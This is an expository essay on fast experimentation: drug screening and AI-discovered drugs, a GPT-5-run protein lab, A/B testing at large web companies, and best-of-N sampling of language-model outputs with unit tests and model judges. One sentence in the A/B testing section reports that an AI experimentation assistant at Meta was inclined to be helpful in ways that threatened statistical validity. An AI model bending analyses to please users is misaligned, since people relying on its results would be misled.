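Predictive validity is hard to measure because companies rarely give people the candidates that fail early tests, so they find out when a promising compound disappoints but not when a rejected one would have worked. Scannell and colleagues estimate that it would take hundreds of candidates to distinguish confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, a difference that could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug entering phase I. Scientists therefore choose their tests largely on judgment, and Scannell and Bosley advise them to trust it more, even if that means screening a tenth as many compounds. According to Drug Target Review, Vertex and Regeneron use this sort of judgment when they favor diseases with exceptionally strong human genetic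 evidence. Mass screening has taken over much of the work of choosing a molecule, but people still have to choose the disease, the target and the test years before they learn whether they were right.

### Docking hundreds of millions of virtual compounds

Computers made the search larger again in the 2010s. In virtual docking, a program fits a model of each compound into a three-dimensional model of the target protein and scores the fit, so compounds can be screened before anyone makes them. In *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes* (2019), Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million compounds against a dopamine receptor in the brain, then had 549 of them made and tested. They found 81 new types of molecule that bound to the receptor, 30 of them strongly. The docking score helped predict binding, since the share of tested compounds that bound fell almost steadily as the score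 got worse.

Docking made tests much cheaper and let chemists screen compounds that no physical library contained. But it only addresses whether a compound binds to a protein, which is a question from the first row of the table above. It can't show whether acting on that protein will help a patient, and it didn't shorten clinical trials.

### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

More recent AI systems also design molecules and propose targets. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), an analysis by Boston Consulting Group, was the first to examine how the resulting drugs performed in people. AI-discovered molecules passed phase I 80 to 90% of the time. ProMarket, discussing the same analysis, puts the historical norm at about half. But their phase II success rate was about 40%, which ProMarket describes as ordinary for the industry.

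Whether 40% is ordinary depends on the comparison. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites the data company PitchBook, which compares the same 40% with an industry average of 29%. PitchBook also noted that AI-focused companies had completed only 10 clinical trials. If the 40% means four successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether these companies differ from the average.

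In a newer comparison, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, matches companies more carefully, setting AI-enabled programs at small and young drug companies against other programs at similar companies. Over the latest three years the AI-enabled programs had a 75% success rate in phase I, well above the others. In phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had reached the end of phase III to analyze. Roland cautions that the group of verified AI programs is small and that success rates across the industry did not change.

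A natural explanation is that AI has improved the proxies for safety and for how the body handles a drug, but not yet the proxies for whether the drug treats the disease. However, most of the programs in Roland's comparison used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that scientists already knew. Drugs for familiar targets may cause fewer unexpected safety problems, in which case some of the success in phase I came from the choice of target.

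The phase I improvement still saves money. Paul and colleagues estimate that raising the phase I success rate from 54% to 85% would cut the cost of an approved drug by about 17%, provided the later rates stayed the same. Raising the phase II rate from 34% to 54%, a smaller improvement, would cut it by about 25%. Better predictions of whether a drug works save more because a drug that fails in phase II has already incurred the cost of all the earlier stages.

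The best test so far of an AI-chosen target is a trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It published the phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhea.

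The trial also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs, which rose by an average of 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years, and lung capacity is a proxy for survival. According to IntuitionLabs, the rentosertib paper cautions that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase II about as often as others, and that none had yet passed phase III.

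Insilico says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a program to a molecule ready for preclinical testing, compared with 4.5 years for the equivalent stages in Paul and colleagues' estimates. AI therefore seems to have made early discovery faster. It has not made the whole process faster, because finding molecules sooner doesn't shorten the time needed to recruit patients or to see how they are doing after a year. Roland reports that development times across the industry grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade. Clinical trials took longer, partly because of slow enrollment, and the IQVIA Institute found that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months.

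### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

Some biological experiments do give quick, direct results. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, announced a project on cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without growing cells. It mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria (the cell extract) and ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. The goal was to lower the cost per gram of one protein. The protein glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield in each well from its brightness, usually after 20 hours.

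Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds of experiments. GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, designed plates of recipes, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. The robots then mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 received the results before designing the next round. Staff changed other things along the way:

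| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no data; staff adjusted the stock solutions to make results less noisy |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff bought some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had proposed |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Staff supplied better cell extract and DNA, internet access, analysis software, and the paper describing the previous record |
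| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts wrote a rubric for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

Including other runs, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. The cost fell from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422. The yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per liter.

It is hard to say how much of this came from GPT-5's choices. Performance jumped in round 3, when better materials, new software and the earlier researchers' paper all arrived together. At the published prices, the mixture became about $390 per liter cheaper, and roughly $330 of that came from using less cell extract and DNA, which had accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the previous record. The standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. GPT-5's recipes may well have kept the yield high despite the smaller amounts of extract and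 DNA, but better extract from the staff probably helped too.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the cell extract, and dealt with ingredients that came out of solution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that protocol improvements and the handling of ingredients needed human oversight. Only 2 of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed in the six rounds had serious flaws. In one of them, an error in converting units left only sugar in the wells.

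The project reduced the labor cost of each test, and fast robots made thousands of tests practical. But Smith and colleagues note that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory, which limits the savings from cheaper AI labor. They also had another language model review the designs in the role of a senior scientist to predict which were worth running. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, so running the experiments was a better guide than the review.

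Even here, the quick test was a proxy, because the robots screened recipes in small wells, where the mixture gets less oxygen than in the larger tubes used for the headline result. Of the six best recipes, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in wells, and the one with the highest yield in wells ranked fifth in tubes. Six noisy results can't establish how well the wells predict the tubes, especially since these recipes had already been selected. To guard against a mismatch, staff picked a varied set of promising recipes and retested them in tubes by hand.

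Smith and colleagues then used one of the winning recipes to make twelve other proteins. A sensitive test detected nine of them, and six reached levels high enough to see with a standard laboratory method. A company that wanted to make one of the others would need to adjust the recipe again, but it could do so quickly because results come back the next day.

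## A/B testing: thousands of live experiments on websites

Unlike drug companies, web companies can test their ideas on real customers straight away. They can show customers a new button or search ranking, measure the response within days, and switch the change off if it does harm. They call this an A/B test, and the largest companies run thousands a year.

### How an A/B test works

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a shorter checkout page leads more visitors to buy.

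1. Developers build the new page.
2. Software assigns each visitor at random to the old page (the control) or the new one (the treatment). It usually does this by scrambling the visitor's ID number, so that someone who returns gets the same version again.
3. The test starts with a small share of visitors, and the software compares the two groups every few minutes. If purchases collapse, it stops the test. If nothing goes wrong for several hours, it adds more visitors.
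4. After a week or two, staff compare the groups on a metric they chose in advance, and keep the new page if it did better by more than chance would explain.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the page they see. A difference between the groups is usually called statistically significant if two identical pages would produce one at least as large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. A change with no effect therefore has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant gain.

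Small improvements take a lot of visitors to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size $\Delta$ (statisticians call this chance the test's power), each group needs about

$$n = \frac{16\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

visitors, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the metric from one visitor to another. If 5% of visitors buy something, $\sigma^2$ is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.1% then takes about 760,000 visitors per group, and a rise from 5% to 5.01% takes 76 million.

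Even giant websites run short of traffic, because small changes take so many users to detect. Ron Kohavi, who led the experimentation team at Microsoft, gives the example of a shop that needs 100,000 users per group to detect a 2% change in revenue. To detect a change of 0.1%, worth $2 million a year to Microsoft's search engine Bing, the same calculation gives 40 million users per group (Kohavi, 2014). Large sites run more experiments on the same traffic by putting each user in tens of them at once. This works as long as the changes rarely interfere with each other, and *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* reports that unexpected interference is rare (Kohavi, Tang et al., 2020).

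Once a company has built the system, each extra test requires very little besides traffic. Product managers set up tests in a web browser, and fewer than about 5% of tests need a data scientist.

### How often good ideas fail

Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 experiments a year by 2020, according to Kohavi and colleagues, although the companies count them differently. About two thirds of the ideas failed to improve their target metric. On search engines, which engineers had already tuned for years, 80 to 90% failed. Many failures were harmful. In an earlier set of Microsoft tests, a third of ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third made things worse, according to slides by Dmitriev (2016).

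The best-known success is a change to the headlines of advertisements on Bing. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on these experiments, describes how an employee suggested in 2012 that Bing lengthen each headline by adding the first line of the text below it. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited more than six months until a developer noticed how easy it would be to code. In the test, the change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year, which made it the best revenue idea in Bing's history. At that rate, the delay cost Microsoft more than $50 million.

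Google had a similar experience with adjustments to its color scheme, which were worth more than $200 million a year even though the company's lead visual designer considered them too trivial to debate. Kohavi and colleagues found no strong correlation between an idea's value and the effort it took to code.

This is unusually strong evidence that experts predict badly, because it comes from thousands of randomized tests of ideas they favored. But the failure rates don't show that their judgment is worthless. Staff had usually discarded the ideas that looked worst before testing, and nobody tests random changes to a search engine for comparison. The figures for search also come from mature products, where most of the obvious improvements are already in place.

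### Many small tests or a few precise ones

With a fixed number of users, a company can test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed that the better choice depends on how much of the total value comes from rare, enormous successes.

In a distribution with a fat tail, the share of ideas with a gain larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large. A smaller $\alpha$ means a fatter tail. Gains ten times as large are a thousand times as rare if $\alpha$ is 3, but only about 20 times as rare if $\alpha$ is 1.3.

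A 2018 draft of the paper, titled *A/B Testing*, gives a simple argument for where the dividing line falls. Suppose the company adopts an idea only if its measured gain is several standard errors above zero (the standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measurement). The standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of users $n$ grows, so the smallest gain that the test reliably catches shrinks at the same rate. Adding up the value of all the gains above that threshold gives

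$$\int_{c/\sqrt{n}}^{\infty} x \cdot x^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dx \;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$$

per idea, where $c$ is a constant. If the company splits $N$ users equally among $k$ ideas, each idea gets $N/k$ of them, and the total value is proportional to

$$k\left(\frac{N}{k}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/2} = N^{(\alpha-1)/2}\,k^{(3-\alpha)/2}.$$

The total value rises with the number of ideas tested if $\alpha$ is below 3 and falls if it is above 3. With $\alpha = 2$, testing four times as many ideas on the same traffic doubles the total value. With $\alpha = 4$, doing so halves the total, because each test becomes too noisy to detect the modest gains that make up most of the value. This argument applies to tests that are small relative to the effects they look for. Once a test is very precise, adding users only helps settle cases where the effect is so close to zero that the decision hardly matters.

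To estimate $\alpha$, the draft analyzed about 1,505 experiments on Bing, which averaged about 20 million users each and typically lasted a week. It measured each idea by its effect on the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The draft put $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives it as 1.31. With that value, the formula implies that testing 20% more ideas on the same traffic would raise the total gain by about 17%. The draft reached a similar conclusion from its full model, and noted that Bing could get the extra 20% by no longer screening out ideas before testing them.

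This supports the case for quick trials, with some reservations. The model leaves out the work of coding each idea. Cheap AI programmers would help, since Kohavi and colleagues say that the supply of ideas and code becomes the limit once a testing system is mature. The calculation also assumes that the rejected ideas are as promising as the ones Bing tested. Bugs in experiments can produce spurious outliers that make a tail look fatter than it is. The draft also warns against applying its estimates to smaller or newer products.

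*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) calculates how best to divide 250 million users among tests when untested ideas are plentiful and tests cost nothing to set up. The best division uses several orders of magnitude more tests than current practice, each with far fewer users.

### False winners and exaggerated gains

More tests also produce more false winners. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good and 900 do nothing. Tests with 80% power will detect about 80 of the good ideas. About 22 of the useless ones (2.5% of 900) will also show a significant gain by chance, so the company will adopt about 102 ideas, more than a fifth of them useless.

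The proportion gets worse if the extra ideas are less promising. If only 10 in another 1,000 are good, the company can expect 8 true winners and about 25 false ones. A useless change may do little damage, but it adds code to maintain, and the company may learn a false lesson about its customers.

Tests overstate the gains even of good ideas that pass. A test's result is the true effect plus random error, and an idea is more likely to pass if its error is positive. In the example, a good idea with a true gain of 2.8 standard errors has an 80% chance of passing the threshold of 1.96. The good ideas that pass have an average measured gain of about 3.15 standard errors, which is 12% too high. The useless ideas that pass have an average measured gain of 2.34 standard errors. Adding up the measured gains of all 102 winners therefore overstates the company's real improvement by about 36%.

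Smaller tests make the exaggeration worse. An idea with a true gain of one standard error passes only 17% of the time, but when it does, its measured gain is about two and a half times the true one. Kohavi and colleagues describe how search teams rerun each winning experiment and take credit only for the gain in the second run, because nobody selected that run for its result. But the second run uses traffic that could have tested another idea.

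Companies can also use past experiments to estimate how far to discount a new result. Azevedo and colleagues found that small measured gains on Bing should be discounted heavily, since most ideas there do very little, and the largest only slightly. The usual significance test is therefore a poor rule for deciding what to adopt. They estimate that Bing should adopt any idea with a measured gain above 0.47 standard errors if adoption costs nothing. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01% loss in quality, the threshold rises to 2.39.

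### Effects that take months to appear

A two-week test measures how people behave during those two weeks, but the company usually cares about whether they will still be customers in a year. According to the 2018 draft, Bing's engineers considered long-run measures of engagement more important than the share of successful searches, but mostly based their decisions on short-run metrics because changes in the long-run ones were extremely hard to detect.

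Extra ads raise revenue immediately, but users may gradually learn to ignore them. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments that Google researchers developed to measure this learning. One group of users sees more ads for weeks or months while a control group sees the usual number. Then both groups see the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what they learned earlier. A second design compares users who see extra ads every day with a group that the software picks afresh each day, so its members see the extra ads too rarely to learn from them.

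Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang's summary, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), calls the two directions of learning "ads blindness" and "sightedness". *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains that a page with more ads has to include worse ones, so people look at and click on ads less, and come back less often. Showing fewer ads earned less in the short term but more in the long term, so Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%.

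A short test can get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% in the first week, but users slowly become 8% less likely to click. Revenue ends up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its old level, a loss of more than 3%. Running a thousand more one-week tests wouldn't reveal this, because they would all have the same bias. To detect the loss, someone has to suspect that users are learning to click less and wait long enough to measure the change.

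Economists have looked for ways to avoid the wait. The surrogate index, which Susan Athey and colleagues proposed, combines several short-run measurements into a prediction of the long-run outcome. Analysts first take past customers whose long-run outcome $Y$ is already known and estimate how it depends on early measurements $S$, such as visits and purchases in the first month:

$$\mu(S) = E[Y \mid S].$$

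In a new experiment they measure only $S$, calculate $\mu(S)$ for everyone, and estimate the long-run effect as the difference in average $\mu(S)$ between the two groups.

This depends mainly on an assumption called surrogacy. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets it out, once we know someone's early measurements and background, also knowing whether they received the treatment must not help us predict their long-run outcome. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Suppose customers who visited often in their first month usually kept their subscriptions. A shop that sends daily reminders may get more visits but lose subscribers, because the reminders annoy customers in a way that the number of visits doesn't reflect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*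 (2024) describes another possible failure, in which a hidden trait, such as enthusiasm for the product, causes both the visits and the renewals. Raising visits then has less effect on renewals than the old data suggest.

The method can work well when the assumption holds. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the method's predictions with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. Choosing whom to target using one to six months of revenue alone did not detectably beat existing practice. This is one success at one company, and checking it still took 18 months. Many companies use a cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes firms that estimate the long-run effect on a metric by using its short-run effect, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

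Companies can also keep a group of users out of all new changes and later compare them with everyone else. Facebook has such a group, and Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used it as a nine-year experiment on advertising. This method measures the combined effect of many changes over a long period, but companies must wait the full period for the result.

### What a test cannot settle

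A/B tests assume that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Suppose a marketplace has 100 items for sale and offers a discount to half its buyers. They buy 60 items instead of 50, which leaves 40 for everyone else. In the test, the discount appears to raise purchases by 50%, but total sales haven't changed. Tests on social networks have a similar problem because users in the two groups talk to each other. Companies can randomize whole cities instead of individuals, but they then have a few dozen units to compare instead of millions.

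Effects on brand and trust are hard to measure with an A/B test because they can spread beyond the group that saw the change. If a company shows misleading prices to 1% of its customers and a newspaper finds out, the other 99% can read the story too, so the harm doesn't appear as a difference between the groups. It may also come long after the test has ended.

Tests of an existing product also can't show which product to build instead. A company needs a working version and a supply of users before it can compare anything. Thousands of experiments improved Bing, but Microsoft couldn't have used them to decide whether to enter the search business. Small changes that each have to beat the current version also tend to lead to a local peak on what Cunningham calls a rugged landscape, meaning a design that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be better. A radically different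 design may fail a two-week test because users are still getting used to it, even though it would pass after a year.

### Variants written by language models

Language models can write advertisements and web pages almost for free, so companies now have far more candidates than they can test. It is unclear whether these candidates win tests more often than earlier ones did.

The most detailed evidence comes from Meta. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model proposed five variants of each message that people had written. A second model, trained on past A/B tests, ranked the variants, and the language model used the ranking to write five more. After repeating this many times and having people review the results, the team sent 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people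 and 40 by AI, to 5.1 million recipients.

The best AI-written message got 45.1% more opens than the best human-written one, and AI wrote all of the top six. But AI also wrote 80% of the 50 messages, so if the two kinds had been equally good, AI would still have written all of the top six about 24% of the time. AI wrote eight of the top ten, which matches its share of the messages. Only 22 of the 50 beat the average human message, and at least two of those were human, so at most half of the AI messages beat it.

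These results are consistent with AI helping mainly by supplying more candidates. Two smaller campaigns also tested more AI messages than human ones (10 against 3 and 25 against 7) and had similar gains (46.7% and 36.2%). A test with equal numbers of each would separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The extra candidates were valuable here because Meta had enough traffic to test them and opens arrive quickly. Lee and colleagues caution that smaller advertisers may not have this advantage. They also report only engagement, such as opens, and not whether the emails led to sales.

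The ranking model was no substitute for the live test. The message it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and none of its top ten beat the best human message. Six messages did beat the best human message, and the model's top 30 contained five of them, compared with an average of between three and four for a random 30. Repeatedly revising messages to rank higher with the model also backfired after the first round. By the scores of a separate model trained on different experiments, the first round improved the messages, but the second and third erased more than half of the gain.

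Other studies of quality have mixed results. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people in a simulated shop saw equal numbers of AI and human advertisements, and the AI ones got only 51.14% of the clicks. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI product ideas were seven times more likely than human ones to be in the top tenth for purchase intent. But the study asked people what they would buy, which is only a proxy for what they do buy. The AI ideas also resembled each other more than the human ones did, which makes each extra idea less useful.

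Live tests without human competitors can't show how a model compares with people. *Beyond Quality* (2025) reports that an improved headline-writing model on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu raised clicks by 1.4% and value to advertisers by 4.0%, but only compared with a more basic model. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) reports that in about 10% of cases, AI-written search ads didn't match the products on the page they led to. Because of errors like these, someone has to check the candidates before customers see them.

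*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes one successful test of an AI system's proposal. The system studied web pages and proposed that centered sign-up forms with a soft shadow would do better. A large consumer brand tried this on half of its page's traffic and got 15,100 sign-ups, against 3,400 from the old design. Experimenters usually distrust results this large until someone repeats them, and one success doesn't show how often the system's proposals work.

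AI can also run and interpret the tests. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, built an assistant for experimenters at Meta and found that its tendency to be helpful threatened statistical validity. They let the model choose which analyses to run but used ordinary code to calculate every number it reported.

### Simulated users

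Simulated customers might make up for limited traffic. Developers give a language model a profile of a shopper, show it one version of a page, and record what it does. Repeating this with many profiles and both versions produces an artificial A/B test. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a system called AgentA/B that sent 1,000 simulated customers to Amazon's website. They responded to small design changes, and the effect was in the same direction as in humans.

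Agents that shop convincingly don't necessarily predict how real customers will react to a change. *SimGym* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier systems and claims its own agents, which draw on records of real shoppers, can reliably predict the results of A/B tests. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) more cautiously favors using simulations to reduce the number of people a test needs, but not to replace them.

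The historical tests that researchers compare simulators against can also be faulty, so a simulator may be right even when its results differ from theirs. The news site Upworthy released a large archive of headline experiments, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) later warned in *Author Correction* that a technical fault may have spoiled the random assignment in 22% of them.

*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) proposes using a simulator to choose what to test on real people, and even a mediocre one could be useful for this. In the earlier example, a company has traffic for 1,000 tests, and 10% of its ideas are good. If a simulator approved 60% of the good ideas and 30% of the useless ones, the company would need about 3,000 ideas to fill its tests, so this works best when ideas are easy to both generate and screen. Of the 1,000 ideas tested, 182 would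 be good instead of 100. The company would find about 145 true winners instead of 80, with slightly fewer false ones.

This argument is weaker if the value of ideas is fat-tailed, with a few extraordinary ideas producing most of it, because the screen's average accuracy then matters less than whether it lets those few through. Bing's managers ranked the most valuable idea in the company's queue near the bottom, and a simulator that has learned from ordinary changes could easily make the same mistake.

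## Many attempts at a program or proof, with a test to choose among them

Testing a program often takes only seconds of computing time, whereas testing a change to a website can require hundreds of thousands of visitors. A language model can also write another version of a program very cheaply, so developers can have it write many candidates, run a check on each, and submit one that passes. Researchers call this repeated sampling, or best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts.

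For programs, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run small parts of the program and compare the results with the correct ones. For numerical answers, it may be a vote that selects the most common answer. A second language model can judge each candidate, and a proof checker can check each step of a formal proof. Papers on language models call all of these methods verifiers. Verifiers differ greatly in how often they accept something wrong.

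### Thousands of attempts at one problem

DeepMind's AlphaCode was an early success for this approach. It wrote an enormous number of programs for each programming-contest problem, then filtered and grouped them down to a small set. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that AlphaCode did about as well as the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried the same thing on a wider range of tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. One task was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems that users had reported in open-source software. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

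Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7% for $51. But extra attempts only help a model that has some chance of success. On contest problems, 10,000 attempts raised one small model's solve rate from 0.02% to 7.1%, while the Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, still solved none.

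The SWE-bench figures depend on the tests being right, because the same tests were used to pick out a successful program and to grade it. A developer with a new bug may have no test for a correct fix and would have to write one first.

Brown and colleagues got much less from repeated sampling when they had no automatic check. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small Llama model found the correct answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick out the correct answers by voting and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the biggest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

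### The chance of submitting a correct answer

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that covers both writing the candidates and choosing among them. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The check accepts a correct candidate with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. The probability that an attempt is correct and passes is then

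$$a = tp,$$

and the probability that it passes at all, rightly or wrongly, is

$$s = a + f(1-p).$$

The developer makes $N$ attempts and submits one of the accepted candidates at random, or nothing if none pass. At least one candidate passes with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Any candidate that passes is correct with probability $a/s$, however many others pass, because the attempts are independent. Multiplying the two gives

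$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in brackets approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the chance of success can never exceed $a/s$.

For example, suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Then $a$ = 0.045, $s$ = 0.064, and the ceiling is 0.045/0.064, or about 70%.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct (coverage) | Chance of submitting a correct one |
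|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 70% |

The check's errors hardly matter at first, but after 100 attempts they account for nearly all the failures. There is also no reason to continue once a candidate has passed, since the next one to pass is no more likely to be correct. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that the first acceptance takes $1/s$ attempts on average, which is about 16 here. In Iyengar's simulations based on contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance kept about the same success rate and used 5 to 25% less of the budget.

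Writing the ceiling as odds makes it easier to see what a check has to achieve:

$$\frac{\text{chance that an accepted answer is correct}}{\text{chance that it is wrong}} = \frac{t}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The check in the example is 45 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. If the model solves a harder problem only once in a thousand attempts, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are 45 to 999, and the ceiling falls to about 4%. This is a serious problem for the argument that quick trials can replace foresight, because a huge number of trials is most useful when $p$ is tiny. If only one attempt in a million is correct, and the check accepts more than about one in a million wrong attempts, most of the accepted attempts will be wrong.

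A check that rejects correct answers does less damage when more attempts are available. With only one attempt, it can be worse than no check. Iyengar describes an AI agent that fixed 32.5% of software problems with one attempt at each. Submitting only the fixes that a model judge approved lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead.

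### Attempts that fail together

The formula applies to a single problem, and using it with the average success rate for a whole set of problems can greatly overstate coverage. The Llama model that Brown and colleagues tested on 128 MATH problems had an average success rate of 27%. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have given 96% coverage. The model's actual success rates on the individual problems give only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

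Switching to a different model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar compared the Llama model with one of Google's Gemma models and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates on individual problems. On 38 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Sharing the attempts between the models raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. The same pattern appears across 175 systems that developers submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software problems. Of these problems, 26 were solved by none of the systems and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of them.

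Voting also fails when a model repeats its mistakes. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer will almost certainly get more votes over thousands of attempts. In Iyengar's figures, majority voting on MATH stays near 43% however many attempts the model makes.

Adding more judges has a similar weakness. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate hardly changed.

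Extra verdicts did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using nine verdicts instead of one meant accepting fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, and with 64 attempts per question it raised the success rate by 4.8 points. Extra judging raises the ceiling only if it improves the ratio $t/f$, and the only way to find out is to measure the ratio on questions with known answers.

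Iyengar therefore recommends running a small pilot on such questions before dividing a budget among models, attempts and judging. In his tests, the division chosen this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible one, whereas every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The rule "always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH because the smallest budgets were too small for even one attempt with the largest model. The method works only if the pilot's problems and models are similar to those that come later, so someone must still judge what counts as similar.

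A correct final answer may also come from bad reasoning. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had a small model make 16 attempts at each of 441 difficult geometry problems with numerical answers. At least one attempt reached the right answer on 68.9% of the problems, but their method of combining votes with a verifier's scores selected the right answer on only 38.0%. The method did particularly badly when only one or two attempts had reached the right answer.

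Yue and Qu then took one correct answer to each of 195 problems and had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning behind it, without telling it that the answer was correct. GPT-5.4 judged the reasoning sound in only 12 cases. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. Yue and Qu chose these examples specially, so the figure isn't an estimate for all correct answers. Still, it suggests that coverage can greatly overstate how often a model has found a usable solution.

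### Faulty unit tests

Unit tests are usually better checks than votes, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. Several models wrote at least 50 programs per exercise. The researchers then ran the more thorough tests on the programs that had passed the original ones.

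Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the thorough ones, which limits how far repetition can help. If 70% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, and a strong model gets 80% right at the first attempt, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy even with unlimited free attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found many such cases. The incorrect programs that passed the original tests were also harder to read than the correct ones.

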